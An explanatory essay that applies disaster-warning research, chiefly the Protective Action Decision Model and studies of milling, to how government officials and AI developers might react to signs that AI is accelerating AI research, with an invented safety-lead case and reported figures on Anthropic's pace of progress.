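# How officials and AI developers would respond to warnings of self-accelerating AI research: lessons from disaster-warning studies

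## Takeoff warnings and the study of disaster warnings

A takeoff warning is a message or published measurement indicating that AI systems have begun to accelerate AI research, or soon will. Government officials and AI developers who receive one must decide how much to believe it and what to do while the evidence is still ambiguous. Disaster researchers have studied such decisions for decades, mostly among households facing floods, storms and accidents. They have found that people seldom act immediately on a first warning, and that most look for confirmation first.

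In an invented case, an AI developer scores each new model on a set of benchmarks (standardised tests of ability) and plots the scores over time. One October the line gets steeper. The company's safety lead suspects that the company's own AI systems have begun to speed up its research, but she has only a handful of data points, most of them from unreleased models, and a run of good ideas the previous winter might explain the change. She can recommend delaying the next training run, which would somewhat weaken the company's position, or wait for another model's scores. A week later, a minister's adviser reads in a two-page note that progress at the company may have doubled. He cannot see the scores. If he takes the note to the minister and it is wrong, the minister may not listen next time, but if he holds it back and it is right, the government loses weeks. Similar events took place in the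 autumn of 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### What the warning is about

Self-accelerating AI research is a loop in which AI systems speed up the work of building better AI systems, which then speed it up further. The loop could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less. This definition of an intelligence explosion follows GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which Alan Chan and colleagues published in September 2026. But if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if researchers run short of computing power for their experiments, AI may speed up progress only for a while.

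Self-accelerating AI research can start much earlier than full automation, since a model that helps human researchers work faster already contributes to the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) used the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and said that the company had not reached that point.

### From detection to protective action

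Five steps lie between the first sign of a threat and the act that reduces the harm:

1. Detection. Someone notices the threat, e.g. a hydrologist who reads a river gauge or a researcher who sees the benchmark line turn.
2. Issuance. Someone decides to tell those who must act. The time between detection and the first warning is the warning issuance delay.
3. Spread. The warning travels onward through broadcasters, colleagues, officials and the press.
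4. Confirmation. Recipients talk, watch others and look for information, which disaster researchers call milling. The part of milling in which they check with another source whether the warning is true is warning confirmation. The minister's adviser might ring a scientist he knows, or look up outside tests of how well AI systems do research.
5. Protective action. This covers anything people do to reduce harm from a threat, such as evacuating a town or pausing a training run. The time between receiving a warning and starting to act is the protective action initiation time.

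Researchers have studied the last two steps extensively, and one stage model divides them more finely. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a National Academies review of how the American public responds to alerts, reports that people almost always wait some time after a warning before they take protective action, and that milling occurs whatever the hazard, the delivery technology or the source. These findings are about the public, so it is an inference, though a modest one, that an adviser or a safety lead will also mill.

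Detection deserves more attention for AI than it usually needs for a flood. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In November it added that this had already happened. Detection lags because a benchmark score describes a finished model. By the time the trend in scores changes, the faster research that produced the model is over, and any protective action that waits for that change comes even later.

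People can also learn of a threat without being warned. An environmental cue is a sign of the hazard that people observe directly, such as rising water. A social cue is other people's behaviour that they take as evidence of the threat, such as neighbours loading their cars. According to the National Academies, people are more likely to conclude that they need to act when environmental cues confirm the warning. In the invented case, the steeper line on the safety lead's own screen is an environmental cue. Another would be a model finishing an experiment overnight when her colleagues had allowed a week for it. The same line becomes a takeoff warning once the company publishes it or includes it in a note to the government.

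The adviser has almost no environmental cues. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outside observers and policymakers find it hard to tell how fast progress is accelerating because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. The adviser does receive social cues, but in late 2026 they conflicted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

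Officials and developers both receive takeoff warnings, but their roles differ. Officials rely on others to detect the hazard, and their protective actions mostly bind or protect other people. A developer receives warnings from its own staff, outside evaluators and rivals' publications, but it also runs the measurements, decides what to publish and carries out the research that creates the hazard. In a flood, separate parties read the gauge, issue the warning and evacuate, and none of them causes the flood. A chemical plant accident is a closer comparison, because the operator may be the first to know of a leak, responsible for warning everyone else, and the cause of the danger. But the operator seldom gains from letting the leak continue, whereas an AI developer whose research speeds up may see its products improve and its rivals fall behind.

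### The evidence at the end of November 2026

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. GovAI gives the share for August 2026 as 26%. In a September post on the index, Anthropic put the February share at under 1% and noted that it used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate the independence of systems like themselves, the figure would be too high. Even with accurate ratings, the index would measure only who does the work. Claude might lead a quarter of it while overall progress is still held up by scarce computing power or a few human decisions.

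Anthropic had other measures of the pace of progress, and until the autumn they indicated that it had less than doubled. A doubling matters because the company's safety policy sets a threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year. Zinner quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

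Economists meanwhile asked whether the loop could keep itself going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if human labour, training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model) and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their basic model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, and AI capabilities, *C*, depend on *A* and on training compute. The rate at which researchers improve *A* is written *Ȧ*. The model links these through elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration when

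$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, it is well below one because ideas become harder to find. The product that follows it represents the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms. If their sum stays below one, growth in *A* slows unless someone adds more people or compute. At exactly one, growth continues at a constant rate.

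To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Each added point on the scale would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their estimate of the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is about 9%. On that estimate the loop exists but is too weak to run on its own. The authors call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, since it rests partly on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, and they think the return has been rising. (They also reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter sense than GovAI's.)

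Their paper dates from 15 September, and the evidence has changed since then. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It is much less confident in its estimate that AI accounts for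 perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

METR reviewed the summer in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the unpublished version of the August report imply an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the yes-or-no answer was much less informative than the estimate behind it.

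Five days later Anthropic changed its answer. In an amended prospectus of 10 November, which Zinner quotes, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not claim to have observed the doubling in current models. This is compatible with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 from the day before, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. If that is right, one of the most direct takeoff warnings so far reached the public in a document written for investors.

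Some protective action has followed. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He also said the company had put off the initial training of its next model until January. He attributed the delay to caution and denied that any safety incident had prompted it.

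### Warning or ordinary progress

Readers who see a warning in these figures can point out that "twice as fast" understates what has changed inside the company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas go first, keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. Cotra therefore estimates that the speed-up in labour is roughly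 ten times today, with wide uncertainty, while Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelve times.

The agreement between those two numbers is only limited evidence that they are right. Cotra's result depends on weighting labour and compute equally, and the staff figure comes from informal polls on the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

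Some evidence also favours ordinary progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like a surge. Factors other than AI probably did more than AI to start the acceleration in late 2025. According to *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's earlier technical reports had suggested a one-time jump from a single exceptional model, Mythos Preview. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant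 contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

The case for ordinary progress is weaker than it was in September. Outsiders who saw Anthropic's internal data concluded that AI now speeds up research there by a worthwhile amount, and the company's leadership largely agrees. Whether the speed-up will compound is much less certain, and all the evidence here concerns one company. METR's estimate does not contradict the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because a company can double its pace while its staff and computing power continue to grow, and their test is about what would happen if those stopped growing. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in this view, which had shifted several times during the work.

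More access would help the adviser only up to a point. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, partly, McCandlish wrote, because it might show other developers how to go faster. So the adviser has to trust METR's judgement. But even the safety lead, who can see everything, would still have doubts. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained unsure how to put it together.

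### What carries over from disasters

Little published work appears to apply disaster-warning research directly to AI. Nobody has observed how officials or developers behave during an intelligence explosion, and the only case of how they respond to signs of one, from the autumn of 2026, is unfinished. Any claim about their behaviour based on flood or storm studies is therefore an extrapolation, and its strength depends on whether the cause of the behaviour is present in both settings.

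Some causes of delay in household evacuations clearly do not apply to AI companies or ministries. The National Academies trace part of the delay to families who will not leave until everyone is together, or who need time to pack supplies and fill the car. An AI company may instead need weeks to work out how to pause a training run safely, and a ministry may need as long to find out what powers it has. Other causes look much the same in both settings. People check an alert with neighbours and relatives because they are unsure whether it is true and whether it applies to them. A minister's adviser has the same doubts when he receives a two-page note about scores he cannot see.

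## The Protective Action Decision Model, stage by stage

The adviser with the two-page note has received a warning but not yet acted on it. Disaster researchers often describe this interval with the Protective Action Decision Model (PADM), which *Intra-family Decision Making in Disaster Evacuations* (Savitt and Ge, 2019) calls the best-researched model of such decisions in emergency management. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) sets out the revised version, which divides the interval into stages. At each stage, people have to answer a question before moving to the next. Those who cannot answer look for more information, which delays protective action and may use up all the time they had.

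### Receiving and understanding a warning

The process starts with environmental cues, social cues and warnings. Some environmental cues are much clearer than others. A tornado's funnel cloud and roar are hard to mistake, but people are likely to misread the sea drawing back before a tsunami. Ionising radiation and some toxic chemicals give no cue, so people near a leak depend on someone else to warn them.

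A warning travels from a source through a channel to a receiver. Its effect depends partly on what the receiver has, such as good hearing, knowledge of the language used, money, a car or friends to stay with. Some people hear directly from the authorities and others from neighbours, so one household may get several conflicting versions while another gets none. The fastest channels often carry the least information. A siren reaches a whole town at once, but people who hear it still have to find out what is wrong.

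Before anyone can weigh a warning, three predecision processes must take place, all of them largely automatic:

- Exposure. The information has to reach the person. Along parts of the Oregon coast, mountains block the signal of the official weather radio.
- Attention. The person has to heed it. This depends on what they expect, what else demands their attention and how intrusive the information is.
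- Comprehension. The person has to understand the words. Lindell and Perry give "millirem" and "hypocenter" as examples of terms that mean nothing to many people at risk. A note to a minister about "algorithmic efficiency" could fail in the same way.

### The three core perceptions

People who have understood a warning interpret it using their existing beliefs about the threat, the possible protective actions and the other people involved. Lindell and Perry call these beliefs core perceptions.

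Threat perceptions are people's beliefs about how likely a threat is and what it would do. Disaster researchers concentrate on the personal impacts that people expect, such as death, injury, damage to their home or disruption of work and school. They also study how often people think and talk about a hazard, because this frequency predicts some precautions against earthquakes even among people who see the same personal risk.

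How people see a protective action matters separately from how they see the threat, because they can be very afraid of earthquakes and still think it pointless to bolt their house to its foundation. They judge an action partly by how well it protects people and property and by whether it has other uses, and these judgements correlate with both what they intend to do and what they do. People also consider cost, time, effort, skill and the need for other people's cooperation, but studies have found that these factors have only small and statistically insignificant effects. The precautions in those studies were mostly cheap, whereas delaying a training run is expensive and needs many people to agree, so the studies are a poor guide to how much cost would influence an AI developer.

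Stakeholder perceptions are people's views of authorities, scientists, the news media, employers and other households. People judge how much each one knows, how far they can trust it and whether protection is its job. Early researchers blamed the low take-up of earthquake precautions on a belief that the federal government was responsible for dealing with earthquakes. An AI developer and a government ministry could each similarly assume that the other is responsible for dealing with self-accelerating AI research.

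### Five questions before acting

The first decision stage is risk identification, in which people ask, "Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?" In studies of floods, hurricanes, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, chemical spills and nuclear accidents, people who believed more firmly in the threat responded more. The second stage is risk assessment, in which people ask, "Do I need to take protective action?" A family may accept that the river is rising and still conclude that the water will not reach its street.

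People who answer yes to both questions begin a protective action search and ask, "What can be done to achieve protection?" Some answers come from memory, as most people know to leave low ground in a flood. Others come from the news, from seeing neighbours pack their cars or from the warning itself. Official advice is often incomplete. For example, notices to boil contaminated drinking water often don't explain whether people also need boiled water for making ice, brushing teeth or rinsing vegetables.

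In protective action assessment, people compare the options, including carrying on as normal, and ask, "What is the best method of protection?" They come away with a plan, which may be detailed or little more than a vague goal. A specific evacuation plan includes at least a destination, a route and a means of transport.

In the last stage, implementation, people ask, "Does protective action need to be taken now?" Acting takes time and money that they would rather spend on something else, so they often wait until the danger seems close enough to justify the disruption. Many people who receive hurricane warnings leave at the last minute and forget that heavy traffic and bad weather will slow them down.

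### When the answer is unclear

A person who cannot answer one of the five questions with a clear yes or no starts a second sequence, which has three stages:

1. Information needs assessment: "What information do I need to answer my question?"
2. Communication action assessment: "Where and how can I obtain this information?"
3. Communication action implementation: "Do I need the information now?"

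The answer to the third question depends heavily on how soon people expect the disaster. People who think it is imminent will contact many others within minutes or hours. After the first eruptions of ash and steam at Mount St. Helens, residents knew where the danger was but not when it would come, and many listened to the radio four or more times a day. A general campaign about earthquakes doesn't give people a definite place or time, so they tend to stop searching and wait for news to reach them, sometimes until the earthquake happens.

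People use what they learn to reconsider the question they could not answer. Lindell and Perry call this the feedback loop. It is very common in sudden disasters, where people typically check a warning with a different source through a different channel. They move on to the next stage once the information is clear. If it is still ambiguous, they may keep searching until they no longer have time to complete a protective action.

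How long people can safely search for information depends on how much time is left and how long the protective action takes. Suppose a household expects a storm in 20 hours and needs 8 hours to reach safety. It can spend up to 12 hours searching, but only 4 if traffic doubles the journey time. A household that plans for an 8-hour journey can therefore search for too long even if the forecast is right.

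Situational impediments can stop people from acting even after they have decided to. Some people have no car, no safe route or no place to go, and others cannot travel because of a disability. Circumstances can also make it easier to act than people expected, but Lindell and Perry think impediments explain most of the gap between intention and behaviour.

### A takeoff warning in the model

The table applies the same stages to the invented October case. The safety lead sees the benchmark line get steeper nine days before the next training run is due to start. His note, which does not mention the run, reaches the adviser a week later, with two days left. Lindell and Perry did not study AI companies or ministries, so every entry in the table is an inference from their model.

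| Stage | Developer's safety lead | Minister's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | She sees the new scores on the company's internal chart. | He gets the note because a colleague in another ministry forwards it. |
| Attention | A product launch takes up her morning, so she studies the chart in the afternoon. | He has forty other papers to read, but the word "doubled" catches his eye. |
| Comprehension | She knows what the slope measures and how much the scores vary by chance. | He first thinks that the model is twice as good. The note means that the company is improving its models twice as fast. |
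| Threat perception | She expects less time to test each model before the next one arrives. | He imagines a serious but vague harm, probably some years away. |
| Protective action perception | She thinks a delay would give her team time for tests, but it would be expensive and the chief executive would have to agree. | He knows of no government that has dealt with this before. |
| Stakeholder perception | She trusts the team that runs the benchmarks and thinks the company should act. | He thinks the company knows most but has its own interests. He assumes the technology ministry is responsible. |
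| Risk identification | She is unsure, because last winter's good ideas might explain the change. | He is unsure, because he cannot see the scores. |
| Risk assessment | If the change is real, her safety tests will be out of date by the time the next model is ready. | If the change is real, the minister may have to act, but he cannot tell whether this year or in five years. |
| Protective action search | She could delay the run, restrict use of the newest model in research or call in an outside evaluator. | He could tell the minister, ask the company for data or find out what the law allows. |
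| Protective action assessment | She prefers a two-week delay because the company can easily reverse it. | He prefers to ask for data because it commits the minister to nothing. |
| Implementation | She has to recommend the delay before the run starts. | No date forces him to decide, so he plans to raise it at next month's meeting. |
| Information needs assessment | She wants to know whether another model's scores fall on the steeper line. | He wants to know whether anyone outside the company has confirmed the doubling. |
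| Communication action assessment | She can ask the benchmark team for early results. | He can ring a scientist he knows. |
| Communication action implementation | She asks the same day and waits three days for an answer. | He leaves a message and does not ring again. |
| Situational impediments | The chief executive is travelling, and other teams have already reserved the computers for the run. | The minister is abroad, and the scientist has signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. |
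| Feedback | The early results fit both explanations. She asks for more tests, with six days left. | The scientist rings back and says that the doubling is possible. He is no surer than before, and the run has started. |

The safety lead can work out how much longer she can keep searching. If each round of tests takes three days, she has time for two more at most, and less if the chief executive needs time to decide. The start of the run gives her a deadline for acting, although she can't work out from it when the harm would come. The adviser could have had the same deadline if the company had put the date in the note.

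### Where AI differs from the hazards in the model

Outside the companies, the adviser has almost no environmental cues, much like a resident near a radiation leak. But public authorities can measure radiation from outside a power station's fence, while a ministry needs an AI company to give it access before it can measure the pace of research inside.

Nobody knows when the impact will come either, or whether it will be a single event. Lindell and Perry apply the model both to emergencies, in which people may pass through every stage in minutes, and to slow decisions such as whether to insure a house or raise it above flood level. A takeoff warning resembles an emergency because an intelligence explosion might leave little time to respond, but it resembles the slow decisions because no forecaster can give officials anything like a hurricane's landfall time. Without one, officials cannot make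 the earlier calculation of hours to spare, and they may wait passively, as people do after an earthquake campaign.

There is also no familiar protective action. People in a flood can remember what others did last time, but an official who accepts a takeoff warning may have no precedent. Developers have had an example to copy or argue about since Anthropic announced its 14-day wait in November 2026, but nobody has shown that such a wait reduces the harm. The action may also be hard to end. Lindell and Perry treat evacuation as temporary, since people go home once it is safe. Nobody has defined when it would be safe to end a pause in AI research, and those who keep one going may have to justify it again every week.

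The model also assumes that the people deciding whether to act are the people at risk. A household that stays too long in a flood may drown. But the adviser faces roughly the same danger from an intelligence explosion as everyone else, and the consequences that fall mainly on him are professional. His answer to "Do I need to take protective action?" may therefore depend more on the risk to his reputation than on the threat itself.

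### What the evidence supports

People routinely try to keep seeing their situation as normal when the evidence shows that it is not. Lindell and Perry use this finding to explain why the first question, whether the threat is real, matters so much. The safety lead could make the same mistake by attributing the new scores to last winter's good ideas, which would let her accept the scores without accepting that anything has changed. She should not dismiss that explanation, since ordinary causes do sometimes account for a jump in progress. Before the next scores arrive, she could write down what they should be if the good ideas are the whole cause, and then compare. If she waits until she has seen them, she can probably make either explanation fit.

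Panic is rare in disasters, although many people believe it is common. Lindell and Perry base this on a 2006 review by a National Research Council committee, and they attribute poor responses to disasters more often to inadequate information than to faulty thinking. This weakens one argument for keeping a takeoff warning from the public. It does little to reassure a minister who fears that investors will sell their shares or that rival developers will speed up, because they could do so without panicking.

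Most of the quantitative evidence comes from studies of hurricanes. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of real hurricane warnings with 11 in which people said how they would respond to an imagined hurricane. People were consistently more likely to evacuate if they received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or an area at risk, saw storm conditions or other people's responses, or expected severe harm to themselves. Demographic variables had weaker effects. The results fit the model well, although Lindell helped to develop the model and write the paper.

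*Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014), which contains an earlier version of the analysis, reports the size of these effects. In real hurricanes, evacuating had an average correlation of 0.36 with receiving an official warning and 0.32 with seeing peers leave. An official warning on its own therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in evacuation, which is the square of its correlation. Even that figure may overstate the warning's own effect, because officials order evacuations where the danger is greatest.

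Official warnings mattered less to respondents who imagined a hurricane (0.15) than to people who had faced one, and the strength of the storm mattered much more (0.31, against 0.07). Only two of the hypothetical studies measured the storm's strength, and in the 2016 version, hypothetical and real-hurricane studies gave similar results for 10 of 17 variables. Still, a government that rehearses its response to an intelligence explosion should be cautious about what it learns. Officials in an exercise may think that strong evidence would lead them to act, but in a real case wait for someone in authority to tell them to.

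A later review, *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), pooled 36 studies and also found that people who lived in mobile homes or saw a greater risk were more likely to leave. Unlike Huang, Lindell and Prater, it emphasized demographic variables, reporting that women and Hispanic residents were more likely to evacuate.

Perceived danger may matter much less where people have lived with a hazard for years. For *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness*, Heath, Lee and colleagues (2018) used telephone surveys of 400 residents in a community beside petrochemical plants in each of four years (1995, 1998, 2002 and 2012). They tested which of the core perceptions predicted whether residents intended to shelter in place, i.e. stay indoors, during a chemical release. Perceptions of protective actions and stakeholder norms predicted this intention, but perceptions of the threat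 did not. Residents' intentions also followed the advice on why sheltering works from Wally Wise Guy, a cartoonish local spokesman for the practice.

Threat perceptions can still be important in other cases. In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, a survey about an imagined hurricane, the strongest predictors were the beliefs that evacuation would reduce harm and that staying at home could get the respondent hurt. The difference may arise because people beside a chemical plant face much the same threat every day and have heard the same advice for years, so their views of the threat may no longer separate those who would shelter from those who would not. Both surveys measured intentions, so neither can show what people would do in an emergency.

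Evidence from a real industrial accident gives some support to the idea that stakeholders matter. After a train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, researchers surveyed 259 people in three states. *What drives household protective actions in an industrial crisis?* reports that environmental cues played a limited role, while social cues and perceptions of fairness and transparency had significant effects.

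The petrochemical survey suggests that more evidence of accelerating AI research may not be enough to make officials act. They may also need an action they think will work and a clear idea of who is expected to take it. This inference is tentative, since a ministry that has never faced an intelligence explosion differs from a town with decades of practice. But officials' lack of practice probably makes the problem worse, because they have no equivalent of the advice to go indoors.

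### Limits of the model

Lindell and Perry accept that few people follow the stages in exact order, and say the sequence describes how people typically decide. A very credible or powerful source can get people to leave at once without explaining the danger or the alternatives. For other sources, they say, the more stages a warning neglects, the more ambiguity it leaves and the longer recipients will search for information. Because the model allows people to skip stages, it is hard to refute. It works better as a checklist for writing a takeoff warning than as a prediction of what a particular official will do next.

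Lindell and Perry say it is also not entirely clear whether the three core perceptions are enough to explain what people do. In their model, for example, living near a hazard should lead to experience of it, which should raise perceived risk, which should lead people to take precautions. The few studies that tested such chains found that they explained only part of the effect. Lindell and Perry suggest that people sometimes respond directly to a source they trust without thinking through the danger, and they call for more research. Huang's surveys after hurricanes Katrina and Rita fit that suggestion, because official warnings had a direct effect on evacuation as well as any effect through the harm people expected.

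The model is weaker still on timing. Lindell and Perry report that researchers are better at predicting whether households will evacuate than when they will leave, and they found no research on how long people take to prepare mentally for protective action. More than a decade later, *Factors Affecting Households' Evacuation Departure Timing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still described departure timing as relatively little studied. This is a serious gap for applying the model to AI, because a correct decision to delay a training run could easily come after the run has finished.

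Finally, the model describes how a single person decides, or how a household does when it acts as one. Savitt and Ge object that it does not explain how several people negotiate a decision, and that researchers have tended to assume everyone in a household has the same incentives. They propose adding factors such as how openly family members communicate and how they share power, but leave the testing to others. Lindell and Perry had already noted that some members of a household may look for information while others pack, but this does not cover disagreement about whether to leave.

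Disagreement is likely in an AI company or a ministry, where the person who first believes a warning can seldom act on it alone. The safety lead may already be comparing a two-week delay with a shorter one while the chief executive still doubts that the benchmark line means anything. If she presents her comparison to him, she will be answering the fourth question while he is still on the first.

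## Why people seek confirmation before they act

The safety lead and her chief executive disagree about whether the benchmark line means anything, and their company has no rule for deciding. Sociologists have studied groups in a similar position since the 1950s, mostly in crowds and disasters. Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian's emergent norm theory, one of the main theories in this field, explains why people who receive an unfamiliar warning usually consult each other first.

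### Milling and emergent norms

On an ordinary day people act largely from habit, but their usual rules do not cover a fire or a strange warning. Turner and Killian thought that people in such situations gather, talk and watch each other to work out what happened, what they should do and who should act first (Kuligowski, 2011, *Terror Defeated*). Turner and Killian called this milling. Someone who offers the others an explanation or a next step is a keynoter, and if the group accepts the offer, it becomes a new norm for that situation. Dennis Mileti, a sociologist who studied public warnings, later used "milling" to mean seeking and sharing information after a warning, as Sutton explains in *Lessons on rumoring, style, and consistency from a haz-mat message*.

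Early versions of the theory treated people in a crisis almost as strangers with no shared norms. Weller and Quarantelli objected in 1973 that people already have norms and relationships when a crisis begins, and Turner and Killian acknowledged this in their 1987 revision. McPhail argued in 1991 that a person's role and experience also affect whether they become a keynoter.

These criticisms apply strongly to an AI company or a ministry. Colleagues there have ranks and a history of working together, but they may have no norm for how fast benchmark scores must rise before they delay a training run. The most likely keynoter is the chief executive, who may understand the benchmarks less well than the others in the room. If he says in the first meeting that the faster rise is a measurement error, the others may stop investigating it.

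### What people get from milling

The National Academies describe milling as the period in which people replace a sense of safety with a sense of personal risk. They divide it into five activities:

- Understanding. People work out what the message means. The adviser first thought that "doubled" referred to how good the model was.
- Believing. They judge whether the message is true.
- Personalising. They ask whether it applies to them. A minister might believe that AI research is accelerating itself and still regard it as the company's problem.
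- Deciding. They choose what to do.
- Searching and confirming. They look for more information and check what they have with someone else.

A source that helps with one activity may be useless for another. METR's assessment of Anthropic could help the adviser believe the note, but it would not help him decide what his minister should do. If he already believes the note and asks a third scientist whether it is true, he loses time and learns little that he needs.

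How long people mill depends partly on the length of the message and how soon they expect the disaster. They also respond faster to hazards they dread, such as nuclear and chemical accidents. It is unclear whether officials dread an intelligence explosion in the same way, and many have probably never thought about one.

### A flood, two towers and a false alarm

On 16 June 1965 the South Platte River flooded Denver. In *Families in Disaster* (1968), Thomas Drabek and Keith Boggs reported on interviews with 278 families who had to leave their homes. Most families reacted to the first warning with disbelief, whether it came from the authorities, people they knew or the news media. In a 1969 paper, Drabek described how they checked. Some rang an authority such as the police, while others asked relatives or neighbours or went to look at the river. Some received confirmation without seeking it,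 because a relative rang with the same news. A few evacuated without ever deciding to, because they went out to check on the flood and officials would not let them return. These accounts depend on what people remembered, but they show that families still felt the need to check even when the police had warned them.

*Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005) provides better measurements, from telephone interviews with 803 World Trade Center survivors for the federal investigation of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Of the 440 from the north tower, which the first aircraft hit, 63% felt the building move, but only 41% thought at first that their own lives were at risk. Before leaving their floor, 70% talked to others, 46% gathered belongings and 28% looked for more information. Most of those who looked wanted to know what had happened,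 and 43% could not find the information they wanted. The delays were often short, with departures peaking one or two minutes after people noticed that something was wrong.

*Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers* (Kuligowski and Mileti, 2009) used the telephone interviews to identify what predicted a longer delay. People took longer to leave if they sought information or did more before leaving. More surprisingly, they also took longer if they saw more environmental cues or thought the event more serious. One possible reason is that people near the damage had more to find out and more colleagues to help. Averill and colleagues built a similar model, in which cues and perceived risk affect delay partly by leading people to seek information. The model explained 49% of the variation in delay in the north tower and 56% in the south tower.

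Averill and colleagues found that delays generally increased on higher floors, whereas in Kuligowski and Mileti's model a lower floor predicted a longer delay. Both can be true, because people higher up saw more smoke and damage, and the model counts the effect of those cues separately. A more serious problem is that researchers could interview only survivors. People still high in the south tower when the second aircraft struck, 16 minutes after the first, were much less likely to survive, so the interviews leave out many people for whom delay was fatal.

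A line on a benchmark chart is a far weaker cue than a swaying building. Since people in the towers still stopped to talk, better evidence of self-accelerating AI research will probably not send officials straight to protective action either. At first, it may even lead them to look for more information.

The third case is a false alarm. On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a text message that warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told them to take shelter at once and ended "This is not a drill." Officials took 38 minutes to announce that it was false. University of Georgia's *Don't panic* summarises a survey of residents led by Sarah DeYoung. Most respondents did not immediately take shelter but looked for more information, often from major news outlets and social media. Through this milling, 16% learned that the alert was a mistake and helped spread the news, by seeing and sharing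 a tweet from Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress.

After the false missile alert in Hawaii, some respondents said they did not trust their local government to handle future emergencies. They also said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. The alert may have damaged trust in missile warnings more than in warnings generally, although people in Hawaii may have trusted tsunami warnings more to begin with. DeYoung adds that, according to the wider research, false alarms generally do not lead people to disregard later warnings. If trust does depend on the hazard, a false takeoff warning would reduce trust in the next takeoff warning more than in what the same company says about other hazards, such as cyberattacks.

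### When everyone else is waiting

People in the towers mostly talked to each other. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by Bibb Latané and John Darley, describes an experiment on what happens when people do not. The researchers asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room and then let smoke in through a vent in the wall. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported the smoke, typically within about two minutes of noticing it. Ten others each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and carried on with the questionnaire.

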